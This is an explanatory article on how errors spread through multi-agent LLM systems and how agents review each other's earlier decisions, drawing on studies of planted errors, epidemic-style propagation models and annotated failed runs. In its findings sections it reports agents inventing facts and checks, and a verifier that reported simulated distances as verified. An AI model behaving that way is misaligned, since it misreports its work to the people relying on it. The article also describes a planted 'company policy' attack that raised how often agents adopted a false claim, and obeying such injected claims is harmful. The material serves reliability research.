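# AI agents that review each other's earlier decisions to stop errors from spreading

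## What does it mean for agents to review each other's earlier decisions?

When AI agents review earlier decisions, one agent checks a decision that it or another agent made earlier in the same task. Developers build these checks into systems that divide a task among several agents because each agent works from what the others have already written. If the first agent gets a number wrong, the others can do careful work with it, and the final answer will look fine despite the error.

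### Agents, runs and layers

In this field, an agent is a large language model (LLM) that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, such as a web search or an edit to a file, receives the result, and chooses again. In a 2025 engineering post, *How we built our multi-agent research system*, the AI company Anthropic defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". The model needs software, called a harness or a scaffold, that feeds it information, carries out its commands and stores its notes. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, count the model and harness together as the agent, which is sensible because either can go wrong.

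A run is one attempt at a task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the record of a run, which is everything the agents wrote, did and saw, from its outcome, which is the real state of things when the run ends. For example, a booking agent may finish by writing that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. A reviewer that reads only the record can miss this error.

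In many systems, one agent, the orchestrator, plans the task, assigns parts of it to other agents, called workers, and combines their results. Anthropic's research product has a lead agent that splits up the user's question, several workers that search at the same time, and a separate agent that matches the claims in the finished text to their sources. Larger systems have more layers of agents, and checking can be one of those layers. *What are hierarchical AI agents?*, an IBM explainer by Belcic and Stryker, describes agents at the top that plan, agents in the middle that turn the plan into specific orders and pass reports back up, and agents at the bottom that do the work.

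Agents that divide up the work often see different information. In *ODSA* (2026), a system for solving hard problems, the orchestrator sees the whole investigation, a worker sees only the problem and its own assignment, and the verifier sees only the problem and the proposed solution. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) note in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that workers under a central orchestrator generally cannot see the full task. The errors a reviewer can find depend a good deal on which of this information it sees.

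### A purchasing system with one wrong note

Suppose a company assigns five agents to buy 600 light bulbs. They must find the cheapest supplier that delivers within two weeks. The agents are a planner (the orchestrator), two researchers, a writer and a checker.

The planner opens the current supplier's price list, which gives €40 for a box of 20, and enters "€40 per unit" in the shared notes. The true price is €2 per bulb. The planner asks the first researcher to find other suppliers that charge less than €40 per unit, and the second to find every supplier's delivery time. The first researcher finds a firm that sells single bulbs at €3. The second reports that both suppliers deliver in time. The writer compares 600 bulbs at €40 (€24,000) with 600 bulbs at €3 (€1,800) and recommends the new firm. The checker confirms both multiplications. The company spends €1,800 on bulbs that would have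 cost €1,200 from the current supplier.

*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026), a paper on an office agent in commercial use, describes the same pattern, in which a value misread at step two leads to a wrong filter at step three and a wrong answer at step six. A decision chain is the sequence of earlier decisions that a later decision depends on. A cascade occurs when one error spreads through later decisions or other agents until much of the system relies on it.

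### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who work on dependable computing, the study of systems that people can justifiably trust, distinguish between faults, errors and failures, which everyday speech mixes up. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. In the purchasing system, the fault is the planner's misreading, the error is the line in the shared notes, and the failure is the recommendation that costs €600 too much.

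Wang and colleagues apply these terms to language-model agents and count both botched tasks and broken rules as failures. An agent that discloses something without authorisation has failed, even if its final answer is good.

An error does not always cause a failure. If the current supplier had been unable to deliver in time, the wrong price would have done no harm. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) marked 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs of agents that operated computers and websites, and found that the agents recovered from 725 of them without help. A reviewer that halts the run at every error would therefore often interrupt agents that would have recovered on their own.

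Whether a problem is called a fault or a failure also depends on which component is being described. When one component passes bad work to another, Avižienis and colleagues treat the first one's failure as a fault for the second. The planner's order to look for bulbs under €40 is a failure of the planner and an external fault for the first researcher. The researcher followed the order exactly, but its result still counts as a failure under their definition, because a system can meet its specification and still fail when the specification was wrong.

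How far back to trace a fault is partly a matter of choice. One could blame the misreading, a price list that puts the box size in small print, or a notes file with no field for the unit of sale. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, by Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, says that the concept of a fault "serves to stop recursion" and that different people will stop tracing causes at different points.

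Language models introduce a new problem for integrity checks, which ordinary computers use to confirm that nothing has altered a stored file. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent's notes can be intact and still wrong. The incorrect line "€40 per unit" would pass an integrity check, so catching the error requires comparing the line with the price list.

### Who reviews whom, and how much of the run

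The simplest arrangement is self-review, in which an agent checks its own earlier decisions. In separate review, another agent checks them, using the same model or a different one. The case for separate review dates back to at least 1834, when Dionysius Lardner, quoted by Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, wrote that the surest check on a calculation is to give it to separate and independent computers (at that time, people), preferably using different methods.

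In a hierarchy, an agent can review the decisions of a peer, a subordinate or a superior. Two researchers who check each other are peers. The planner in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* reviews its workers by comparing each result with the original task before it commits to the next step. In one benchmark run, the planner changed its plan on about 38% of tasks, but mostly because a source had failed to load or respond, which is easier to notice than a plausible wrong number.

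In upward review, a worker questions its instructions. This is unusual in these systems, and Reid and colleagues write that an agent typically accepts flawed input uncritically as a premise for its own work. *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a study of search systems, gives a reason to want upward review. Orchestrators in the study added wrong details to the questions they passed on, so a worker could answer the altered question correctly but still get the user's question wrong. The added detail sometimes survived even when the worker found evidence against it. A worker can object only if it can compare its instructions with something else, such as the user's own words or an outside fact.

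Reviews differ in depth as well as direction. A reviewer may get only the latest output or the whole decision chain behind it. Here are the possibilities for the light bulbs.

| Reviewer | What it has to go on | What it could find |
|---|---|---|
| Planner, reviewing itself | Its own note, and the price list if it opens it again | The box of 20, but only in the price list |
| Second researcher, checking the first as a peer | The shortlist with its "€40 per unit" limit, and the current supplier's delivery page, which shows boxes of 20 | A clash between "unit" and "box" |
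| Planner, checking the first researcher | The shortlist and its own order | Nothing, because €3 is less than €40 |
| First researcher, questioning its order | The order, and market prices near €3 | That €40 for one bulb is suspiciously high |
| Checker with the recommendation only | Two multiplications and a conclusion | Nothing, because the arithmetic is right |
| Checker with the whole decision chain | Recommendation, orders, notes and price list | The wrong note and the decisions that rest on it |

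The planner's check on the researcher fails because the planner compares the result with its own mistake. The first researcher never sees the price list, but it still has a fair chance of catching the mistake because it has seen what bulbs cost elsewhere. Seniority is of little use here, and the useful reviewers are those that have another way to check the facts.

Reading only the latest output takes less compute and is sometimes enough. The verifier in *ODSA* gets the problem and the solution, which is sufficient when the problem statement contains every fact needed to judge the answer, as it does in most mathematics. Judging a purchase requires facts from a price list, which a reviewer can find by reading the whole chain, but it is easier to overlook a single line in a much longer text. Designers must also decide which layer a reviewer belongs in and when it should check.

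### Recall, precision and false alarms

Suppose 8 of 20 runs of the purchasing system contain a wrong price and the other 12 are sound. The checker flags 10 runs, 6 of which contain a wrong price.

Recall is the share of real errors that the reviewer flags: 6 of 8, or 75%. Precision is the share of its flags that are right: 6 of 10, or 60%. The other 4 flags are false alarms, and 2 bad runs slip through. Either figure is easy to push up at the expense of the other. A checker that flags all 20 runs has a recall of 100% and a precision of 40%. One that flags a single run, correctly, has perfect precision and misses 7 errors out of 8. (Some studies count whole failed runs instead of single errors, which can give a different recall for the same reviewer.)

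Precision also depends on how common errors are. The checker above wrongly flags 4 of 12 sound runs, or a third. At the same rates, if it reviewed 8 bad runs and 60 sound ones, it would still catch about 6 of the bad runs but would raise about 20 false alarms, so fewer than one in four flags would be right. A reviewer that does well in a test full of planted errors can therefore raise mostly false alarms in a system where errors are rare.

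Results from small samples also need caution. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), a set of fixed program checks caught all 110 failed runs by a small model and raised no false alarms on the 10 sound ones. This is strong evidence that the checks catch failures on that set of tasks, but weak evidence that they rarely raise false alarms. A checker that wrongly flags one sound run in four would still pass all ten about 6% of the time.

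An automatic judge can mistake an agent's review of a teammate's work for an error. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-examined a study in which three agents planned a trip and the researchers had planted errors, such as weather for the wrong month. The automatic judge marked some messages as hallucinations (invented facts) when the agent was reporting a teammate's mistake. Scoring messages this way penalises agents for reporting errors, which is what a reviewer should do.

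### Finding, locating and repairing

If the checker flags the purchasing run because the €24,000 looks odd, it has detected that something is wrong. To locate the error, it must identify the step where the run first went wrong, which is the planner's note. To repair the error, the system must correct the note and also the search limit, comparison and recommendation that came from it. Contaminated state means plans, notes, messages and files that contain an error and are still in use. One way to remove it is a rollback, which returns the system to an earlier state without the error. Avižienis, Laprie and Randell had already listed detection, diagnosis and recovery as separate jobs for hardware and software, and called an undetected error latent.

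Which step a reviewer should locate depends on the standard used. Wang and colleagues look for the origin, the earliest step at which the state went wrong in a way that led to the failure. They compare it with human labels that mark a "decisive" step, one whose correction would have avoided the failure. In the light bulb example, the origin is the note, but a correct comparison by the writer would also have saved the €600. A reviewer that names the writer's step is therefore wrong if the target is the origin, but arguably right if it is the decisive step.

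*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how much it helps a model to be told about an earlier error. The researchers took 619 failed runs by six models on long desktop tasks and restored the computer to 2,250 points at or after the step where the error occurred. The same model then had to finish the task from each point. Without a hint, the models succeeded in 102 of the 2,250 cases. They succeeded in 145 when told that an earlier error existed, and in 226 when also told its location and type. Most of these cases came from weak models that could rarely finish such tasks, so the three strongest models provide a fairer test. They succeeded in 69 of 383 cases without a hint, 93 with the warning, and 141 with the error's location and type. The hints stand in for a reviewer that is always right, yet even with the most detailed hint, the three strongest models failed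 in more than 60% of cases.

Kuang, Li and colleagues found a similar gap in mathematics in *From Atomic to Agentic* (2026), using models that are now about a year old. They separately scored how well the models judged whether a solution was correct, named the first wrong step, and proposed a fix. The models could locate some errors and explain why a change was necessary, but had trouble turning the explanation into a usable next step.

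Agents also don't always find an error before repairing it. Of the 725 errors that agents got past in the study by Duan and colleagues, 172 disappeared with no visible sign that the agent had recognised them. In one example, an agent keeps switching between two product pages, learns nothing new, and then picks the right product.

A more troublesome case for anyone who builds reviewers is when an error is detected but trying again doesn't fix it. In one experiment in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, the researchers planted five kinds of error, and all 21 alarms led to a repair attempt. Trying again worked only for errors in which the agent had drifted from its goal, and it fixed 4 of those 5 cases. In the purchasing system, the writer would make the same recommendation on a second attempt because the planner's note would still be there.

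## How does one wrong decision spread through a system of agents?

A long task gives an agent many chances to go wrong. If it makes an error on 2% of steps, its chance of getting all 50 steps of a task right is 0.98^50, or about 36%. At an error rate of 1%, the chance is about 61%. This gives a reasonable first estimate of how often long tasks fail, but it includes only new mistakes. In the purchasing system, the planner made the only mistake and the other agents built on it.

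### What the arithmetic of long chains assumes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) describes a calculation that assumes every step carries the same risk of error, an error at one step does not change the risk at the next, and the agent never corrects itself, so a single error ruins the task. If p is the chance of getting a step right, the agent has an even chance of finishing a task of ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is about 34 steps when p is 98% and 69 when p is 99%, so halving the error rate roughly doubles that length.

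Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applied the same idea to task length, measured by how long a human would need. If the risk of failure per minute is constant, an agent has a half-life, which is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. It would then succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long.

Ord has since replaced the constant rate with one that falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot establish a falling rate either, because tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose half of a set of tasks carry a 10% risk of error per step and the other half carry 1%. The average risk on the first step is 5.5%. By step 21, most of the runs still without an error are on the easier tasks, so the average risk among error-free runs has fallen to about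 2.2%, although no task has become easier.

Zhao also tested whether a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one. In four experiments on two open models, Zhao doubled the number of steps and compared accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. Accuracy on those steps was lower in the longer version every time. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the drop.

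Assuming that errors are independent also gives poor predictions. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models jobs requiring a series of requests to web services. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single subtasks, so if its errors were independent it would pass about 35% of chains of 20, but it passed 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which only requires the last subtask and any earlier ones the grader treats as essential to be correct. Wan and colleagues also suggest that a model that copes with the early parts of a job tends to cope with the later parts, so its errors cluster in a few runs instead of spreading evenly across all of them.

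Earlier errors can also make a model more likely to make new ones. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list that paired words with numbers, and at each turn asked them to look up a word and add its number to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the more new errors the models made, and larger models were no better. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem. Since leading models now reason this way, the effect probably matters less than it did in 2025.

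This test counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even when that total was wrong. A model can therefore avoid new errors and still carry an old one to the end, as the light bulb agents did with the price.

### How agents adopt a false claim

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model what happens to a single false claim after it enters a system. They count an agent as having adopted the claim if its output states or implies it, or if its conclusion would not hold without it. The first researcher in the purchasing system has adopted the claim that a bulb costs €40 because its shortlist depends on that price, even if it never repeats the price. An agent that mentions the claim to reject it has not adopted it.

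The model resembles those that epidemiologists use for infections. Agents work in rounds, and in each round an agent reads messages from the agents it has links to and writes its own. The chance that agent i relies on the claim in the next round is

s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) [1 − ∏(1 − β a_ij s_j(t))]

where:

- s_i(t) is the chance that agent i relies on the claim in round t.
- a_ij is 1 if agent i reads agent j's output, and 0 if it does not.
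- β (beta) is the chance that an agent adopts the claim in one round from one other agent that holds it.
- δ (delta) is the chance that an agent drops the claim in one round, whether it forgets the claim, corrects itself or learns better from an outside check.
- ∏ means that the terms for all the other agents are multiplied together.

The first part of the equation covers agents that already hold the claim and keep it, and the second covers new adopters. The product is the chance that none of the agents that agent i reads passes the claim on, so one minus the product is the chance that at least one does. The factor (1 − s_i(t)) is there because only an agent that does not yet hold the claim can adopt it.

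The model assumes that each exposure is an independent attempt and that every link has the same β, so a worker is as likely to believe its manager as the manager is to believe the worker. It also follows only one claim and assumes that agents never make new mistakes.

Suppose four agents all read each other, and one of them starts with a wrong claim. For a similar network of five agents, Xie and colleagues estimated β, the chance that an agent adopts the claim from another agent in one round, at 0.37, and δ, the chance that an agent holding the claim drops it, at 0.025. With those values, the expected share of agents holding the claim after the first round is (0.975 + 3 × 0.37)/4, or about 52%.

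In the second round, an agent can pick up the claim from more than one other agent. Each of the three agents that started out right has a 0.37 chance of having already adopted the claim and, if it has, a 0.975 chance of keeping it, which gives about 0.36. It has a 0.63 chance of not having adopted the claim and, in that case, a 0.52 chance of picking it up from at least one of the others, which adds 0.33. Its total chance of holding the claim after the second round is 0.69.

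| Round | Agent that was wrong at the start | Each of the other three | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

If the agents carry on, the average levels off at about 0.97. It stays slightly below 1 because agents occasionally drop the claim, but they soon pick it up again from the others.

### When a small error grows

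Xie and colleagues also derive a condition for whether a rare error will spread at first. When every s is close to zero, nearly all agents are still free to adopt the claim, so the factor (1 − s_i(t)) is close to 1. It is also very unlikely that two agents pass the claim to the same reader in the same round, so the chance that at least one succeeds is roughly the sum of the separate chances. The equation then becomes

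s(t+1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA] s(t)

where s(t) lists the chances for all the agents, A is the table of links a_ij, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged. Multiplying by the same matrix every round eventually makes the list grow or shrink by a constant factor. Here that factor is (1 − δ) + βρ(A), where ρ(A), the spectral radius of A, is the size of its largest eigenvalue. It measures how strongly the links feed back into one another. If every agent reads k others, ρ(A) is simply k. The error grows when the factor is above 1, which means when βρ(A) > δ.

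In the example, each agent reads three others, so βρ(A) is 3 × 0.37, or 1.11. The recovery probability δ cannot exceed 1, so no rate of recovery is high enough to stop the early growth, and the adoption rate β has to fall. With δ at 0.025, β would have to drop below about 0.008. The layer that Xie and colleagues built to check messages between agents works mainly by reducing adoption, since their estimates of β fall sharply when it is on.

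Recovery still affects how far the error spreads. In the same four-agent network, a δ of 0.5 lowers the eventual average from 97% to about 46%, and a δ of 1 lowers it to about 7%. The condition has the same result in all three cases because it only covers whether a small error grows at first.

### A chain that should have been safe

The condition never predicts growth in a chain where each agent reads only the one before it. No path of links in such a chain leads back to its starting point, so ρ(A) is 0, and so is βρ(A). Yet adoption ended at 92% in the five-agent chain that Xie and colleagues tested, with β estimated at 0.92 and δ at 0.005. That chain had only forward links, so a hidden loop cannot explain the result.

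The likely explanation is that the spectral radius describes growth over many rounds, while an error in a short chain can do its damage before then. If each agent has a 92% chance of passing a claim on, an error has a 72% chance (0.92⁴) of surviving the four handovers to the fifth agent in a single pass, without having to multiply. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) model this directly in *From Local Errors to System Failures* by adding up the effect of an error along every path from its source to the final answer. A run with a fixed number of steps has a finite number of paths, so the sum needs no condition about long-run growth.

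In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) derive a similar threshold from a model with more stages. An agent can hear a claim without adopting it, reject it before passing it on, or correct it later and then lose the correction. Their result requires a network in which every agent can eventually influence every other, which rules out one-way chains. Even where it applies, the threshold doesn't sharply separate errors that spread from errors that die out. In simulations of 32 agents with a growth measure of 1.2, above the threshold of 1, only about 20% of the errors reached seven or more agents, and many died out by chance.

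Xie and colleagues also tried a version of the chain in which each link had a 30% chance of running backwards as well as forwards. A single backward link raises ρ(A) from 0 to at least 1, so by their measure this network should be more dangerous than the plain chain. Adoption ended lower, at 82%. (There is a 24% chance that the random draw added no backward links at all, so this comparison is only suggestive.)

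There are also reasons to be cautious about the model's close match to the data. The "false claim" was a random codeword, and an agent counted as infected if its output contained the exact string. Copying a codeword differs from relying on a wrong price. The researchers ran 20 trials of five rounds for each network and adjusted β and δ to match four points on the curve. They also started every agent in the model at the average level seen in the first round, instead of starting one agent at 1 and the rest at 0. The fit is therefore weak evidence of how well the model follows a single error from one agent to the next.

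The condition is best used as a rough guide for systems in which agents keep rereading each other's work. It implies that errors spread faster early on when agents adopt them easily or when feedback is dense. It can't show that a pipeline is safe, and Xie and colleagues call their risk measure "not a deployment guarantee or calibrated risk predictor".

An agent with more links exposes more agents to its errors. Niu and colleagues connected six copies of the model grok-4.3 in three ways, gave one copy a false answer, and counted how many of its neighbours accepted it. On average, 0.67 of two neighbours accepted it, 1.33 of four, and 1.67 of five, which is a third of the exposed agents in every network. This result follows almost directly from the setup, because the researchers told each agent how reliable its own source and its neighbours' reports were. The model followed those numbers in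 all 420 decisions, and two of the six reliability levels were low enough for an agent to accept the false report.

Adding links between agents need not make an error spread faster if each agent's influence is limited. Niu and colleagues show that when a sender divides a fixed amount of communication among its readers, adding readers reduces its influence on each one, and the error's early growth rate stays the same. Predicting how fast an error will grow therefore requires knowing how much attention each message gets, as well as who talks to whom.

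### One planted error in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues next planted an error in systems built with six widely used frameworks, which are software kits for assembling agents. Each system had three or four agents. The error was a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, and they put it in the first agent's standing instructions.

In five of the six systems, every agent had adopted the notice by the end. In the sixth, a LangChain pipeline, adoption averaged 89%. In the chains, the error spread one agent at a time. In systems with a central manager, it spread to the workers as soon as the manager adopted it. In systems where all the agents shared one conversation, it reached everyone within three messages.

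Some of these systems had an agent assigned to review the work or check its quality, but it made little difference. The reviewer in the LangChain pipeline saw only the earlier agents' output, so its information about the data source came from agents that had probably already accepted the notice. The checker that confirmed the multiplications in the purchasing system was in the same position.

The 100% figures come from a demanding setup, because developers train models to follow their standing instructions. In a separate experiment, Xie and colleagues put a false claim into an ordinary message instead. When they stated it plainly, the rate at which it reached the final result was near zero in most combinations of framework and task. The highest rate was 47%, for a MetaGPT system working on mathematics problems. When they presented the claim as company policy, the rate rose to between 85%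 and 100% in every framework except CrewAI. This was a deliberate attack, but it is relevant to honest mistakes too, because the planner's wrong price reached the first researcher as part of an order, which carries the same kind of authority as company policy.

Agents that adopt an error don't always give a wrong final answer. Yu and colleagues ran three models in six arrangements on questions that require facts from several documents, and compared final accuracy with and without a planted factual error. Accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average when a single agent received the error, and by 16 to 27 points when all of them received it through the shared input. In the worst case they highlight, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in a system where all the agents exchanged messages.

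A single agent's error appears much less harmful here than in the six frameworks. The results don't contradict each other, because the experiments put the error in different places and measured different things. If only one agent has the false fact, the others can still work from sound evidence. A wrong line in shared notes is closer to the second case, because every agent that opens the notes gets the error directly, whether or not another agent passes it on.

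### Managers, workers and late corrections

How far an error spreads depends heavily on where it starts. Xie and colleagues compared planting the same error in the central manager and in a worker. An error in the manager spread to 100% in both systems they tested, while an error in a worker reached 9.7% in the LangGraph system and 15.9% in the CrewAI one.

The links alone do not explain a gap of this size. In a network where one manager exchanges messages with each of three workers, the theory of early growth gives the manager about 1.7 times the influence of a worker. The measured ratios were about 10 and 6. One plausible reason is that workers accept a manager's instructions much more readily than the manager accepts a worker's report. A model with a single β for all links cannot represent this difference.

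If the figures for workers are shares of agents, as in the main experiment, they are lower than the 25% that one worker out of four would produce by always keeping the error. In many runs, then, either the worker with the false notice must have left it out of its output, or the manager must never have called on that worker. A central manager thus protects the system from workers' errors but exposes it to the manager's own, which is a reason to check the manager's decisions first.

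Xie and colleagues also varied the timing of corrections, introducing one at the second, fourth or sixth step. By then, an average of 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 rounds of contaminated context, respectively, had built up. They describe this as "consensus inertia", a growing resistance to correction. However, the count covers only what happened before the correction, and it would rise with time in any system where an error goes unnoticed. It measures how much earlier work a late correction has to deal with, not whether the agents accepted the correction. That amount can be considerable in real failures, where Wang and colleagues found a median of five recorded hops between the origin of an error and its first visible symptom.

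### When later agents reduce the error

An agent that receives a false claim may correct it. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes this from two bad outcomes, in which an agent passes on an error or replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. The model by Xie and colleagues allows for correction through δ, but it does not cover agents replacing correct answers with wrong ones, because it tracks a claim that is false from the start.

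In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) examine all the claims in a text, both true and false. They had two or three models write in turn about topics such as photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. Each model saw the original question and everything the earlier models had written. In the main set of 500 runs, the models made all the errors themselves, with none planted by the researchers.

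The researchers split each text into individual claims and compared them with reference facts. They combined the results with another model's judgement into a hallucination score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. Three measures describe how the score changes. The relative change ρ_i (unrelated to the spectral radius) compares each agent's score with the previous agent's. The total change Γ is the last agent's score minus the first agent's. The amplification factor is the last score divided by the first, so a value above 1 means hallucination increased.

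| | Two agents | Three agents |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination score, first agent | 0.413 | 0.422 |
| Hallucination score, last agent | 0.345 | 0.272 |
| Total change | −0.067 | −0.150 |
| Amplification factor | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Factual accuracy, first agent | 0.795 | 0.789 |
| Factual accuracy, last agent | 0.790 | 0.769 |

The hallucination score fell in both cases, and it fell further with three agents. Factual accuracy also fell slightly. Both can fall together partly because an agent can lower its hallucination score by leaving things out. When Jamshidi and colleagues followed claims from one agent to the next, they classed 35% as corrected and 19% as weakened, meaning closer to the facts. Another 21% stayed just as wrong and 7% got worse. Agents deleted 11% of the claims, and in about 4% of cases they "overcorrected" by distorting or removing something true.

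Each model's average score matches the score for its position in the chain, which means that GPT-5.3 always went first and LLaMA-3-70B always went third. The improvement in the main result could therefore come from the reviewing or from LLaMA writing text that scores better.

Jamshidi and colleagues also changed the order of the models, which helps separate the effect of review from that of the last model. Chains that ended with LLaMA had final scores of 0.263 and 0.271, and chains that ended with GPT-5.3 had 0.326 and 0.338, so the choice of last model clearly matters. But GPT-5.3 averaged about 0.418 when it wrote first, so it did noticeably better when it had two earlier drafts to work from. Its factual accuracy was about 0.79 in either position. The loss of accuracy in the main experiment may therefore be due more to LLaMA than to review itself.

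Jamshidi and colleagues also propose an equation for longer chains, in which each agent's score is a fraction α of the previous agent's score plus an amount that depends on the question. If α is below 1, an early error fades, but the score settles above zero because every agent adds some errors of its own. They leave estimating such coefficients to future work, so this is still a hypothesis about long chains.

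The results probably differ from those for the six frameworks because the agents had different tasks. Jamshidi and colleagues' models were rewriting a text about well-known subjects, so they could compare a doubtful claim with their own knowledge. The agents in the frameworks had a job that relied on the notice about the data source, which their general knowledge could neither confirm nor refute. The price of a particular supplier's light bulbs is closer to that notice than to a claim about a well-known subject. Outside evidence helped even on the well-known subjects, where a single model with retrieved reference documents was more factually accurate than the chain of three.

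## Where do errors enter, and does anyone use the evidence against them?

Experiments with planted errors show how a false claim spreads, but the researchers choose where it starts. Finding where agents' own errors begin requires reading failed runs from start to finish. Wang and colleagues did this for 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems, tracing each failure back to its first error and looking for anything that contradicted it.

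### How the researchers examined the runs

Of the 95 runs, 88 come from Who&When, a public collection of failed runs that Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* The agents had to answer practical questions, for example by searching the web. Twenty-nine of these runs used Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs four workers. The other 59 used CaptainAgent, which assembles a new team under a manager for each question. The remaining seven runs come from a collection that Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) published with *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, and are too few to compare with the rest.

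For each run, an annotator filled in a 38-field record covering the step where the error entered, what kind it was, how it spread, what contradicted it, who noticed, and what they did about it.

Anthropic's Claude, a language model, annotated the runs, with a separate copy reading each one in full. It had to link every claim about timing to a particular step, so a reader can check its work. However, Wang and colleagues did not have people annotate the same runs, so they don't know how often a human would agree.

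People also find it hard to locate the source of a failure. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators worked separately on failed runs. Their agreement was 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), all three annotators chose the same point of failure in 74% of cases. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that language models can also disagree about the cause of a failure when they have the same inputs and definitions. The exact counts from the 95 runs are therefore less reliable than the broad pattern.

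The Who&When runs allow a partial check, because people had marked the decisive step in each. Claude chose the same step in 40 of the 88 runs and came within one step in 52. It chose an earlier step in 37 runs, usually because the plan or a list of facts already contained the wrong assumption that the later step acted on. In the 11 runs where it chose a later step, the agents had mostly repaired the marked error, and a different error caused the failure.

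The distinction between an error's origin and the decisive step explains less of the difference than Wang and colleagues suggest, because Zhang and colleagues count the earliest decisive step when a run has several. If correcting the earlier step Claude chose would have rescued the run, the human annotators should have chosen that step too. Either they missed some early errors or Claude traced some failures too far back, and nobody has rerun the tasks to find out. The annotators were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

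### Early errors, mostly bad decisions

In the Who&When runs, the median error entered 18% of the way through, around step 2 of a ten-step run. The median gap between an error and the visible failure was 67% of the run. Part of this gap comes from the definition, since an error counts as visible only when the system gives its wrong final answer or the run ends. An attentive reviewer could have seen many of these errors sooner.

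| What went wrong at the start | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An agent made a wrong decision although it had adequate information | 40 | 42% |
| An agent invented a fact, a result or a check | 25 | 26% |
| An agent misread or dropped something it had seen | 10 | 11% |
| Agents garbled a handover | 8 | 8% |
| A tool or its interface failed | 7 | 7% |
| The task description was defective | 4 | 4% |
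| An outside system failed | 1 | 1% |

The planner that misread the price of light bulbs would belong in the third row. In one of the invented cases, an agent gave a mapping tool the placeholder "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY" instead of a real key, and the tool reported success.

These kinds of error need different reviews. If an agent had adequate information but decided badly, a reviewer with the same information could in principle find the mistake. An invented fact may look reasonable, so the reviewer has to check where it came from.

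The mix of initial errors also depends on the system. Invented facts started 39% of the CaptainAgent failures but only 7% of those in Magentic-One. Another 20% of CaptainAgent failures began before the team started work, because the manager garbled the task or gave the team a different one. CaptainAgent ran on a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, so current models may well invent facts less often.

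Wang and colleagues also found a cause of failure that was no agent's fault. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in the full collection, the model provider's content filter crashed the orchestrator by rejecting one of its requests. In 25 of those runs, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human labelers blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of those 25. This result comes from a text search of the raw logs, so it does not depend on Claude's judgement. It also means a reviewer that looks only for an agent at fault will sometimes blame one wrongly.

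### Evidence that agents saw and did not use

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), there was evidence against the error before the failure. In 32 of those 68, the evidence was already there when the error entered. Agents acted on it in only 7 runs. In 41, an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on regardless. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

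The 41 silent cases and 19 acknowledged ones make up 88% of the runs that contained evidence. The purchasing system would be a silent case, because its second researcher saw the boxes of 20 but reported only delivery times.

An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%). The flag came from the agent that made the error or its orchestrator in 17 of these runs, from a tool or verifier in 9, and from another agent in only 3. In another 14 runs, an agent expressed doubt, for instance by writing "please verify", but nobody followed up.

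In 34 runs, agents tried again, changed the plan or responded in some other way. None of these responses fully removed the contaminated state, although four removed part of it. Typically, the agents chose a new next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem. Magentic-One's orchestrator could detect that its team was repeating the same steps and write a new plan, but the same loop could then return in a different form.

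The absence of any successful response is less surprising given that the study includes only failed runs, and each record traces an error that led to the failure. If agents had completely removed an error, it could not have caused the failure and would not be in the count. The 88% figure has a milder version of the same problem, because runs in which agents used the evidence in time were more likely to succeed and so be excluded. The study shows that failed runs often contained evidence that could have helped, but estimating how often agents use such evidence requires looking at successful runs too.

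### Coding agents that failed and succeeded

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that work through a computer's command line, combining seven models with three harnesses on 89 tasks. Of its 1,794 complete runs, 1,184 failed and 610 succeeded. Each run had a single agent, so the study covers how errors begin and persist but not how they pass between agents.

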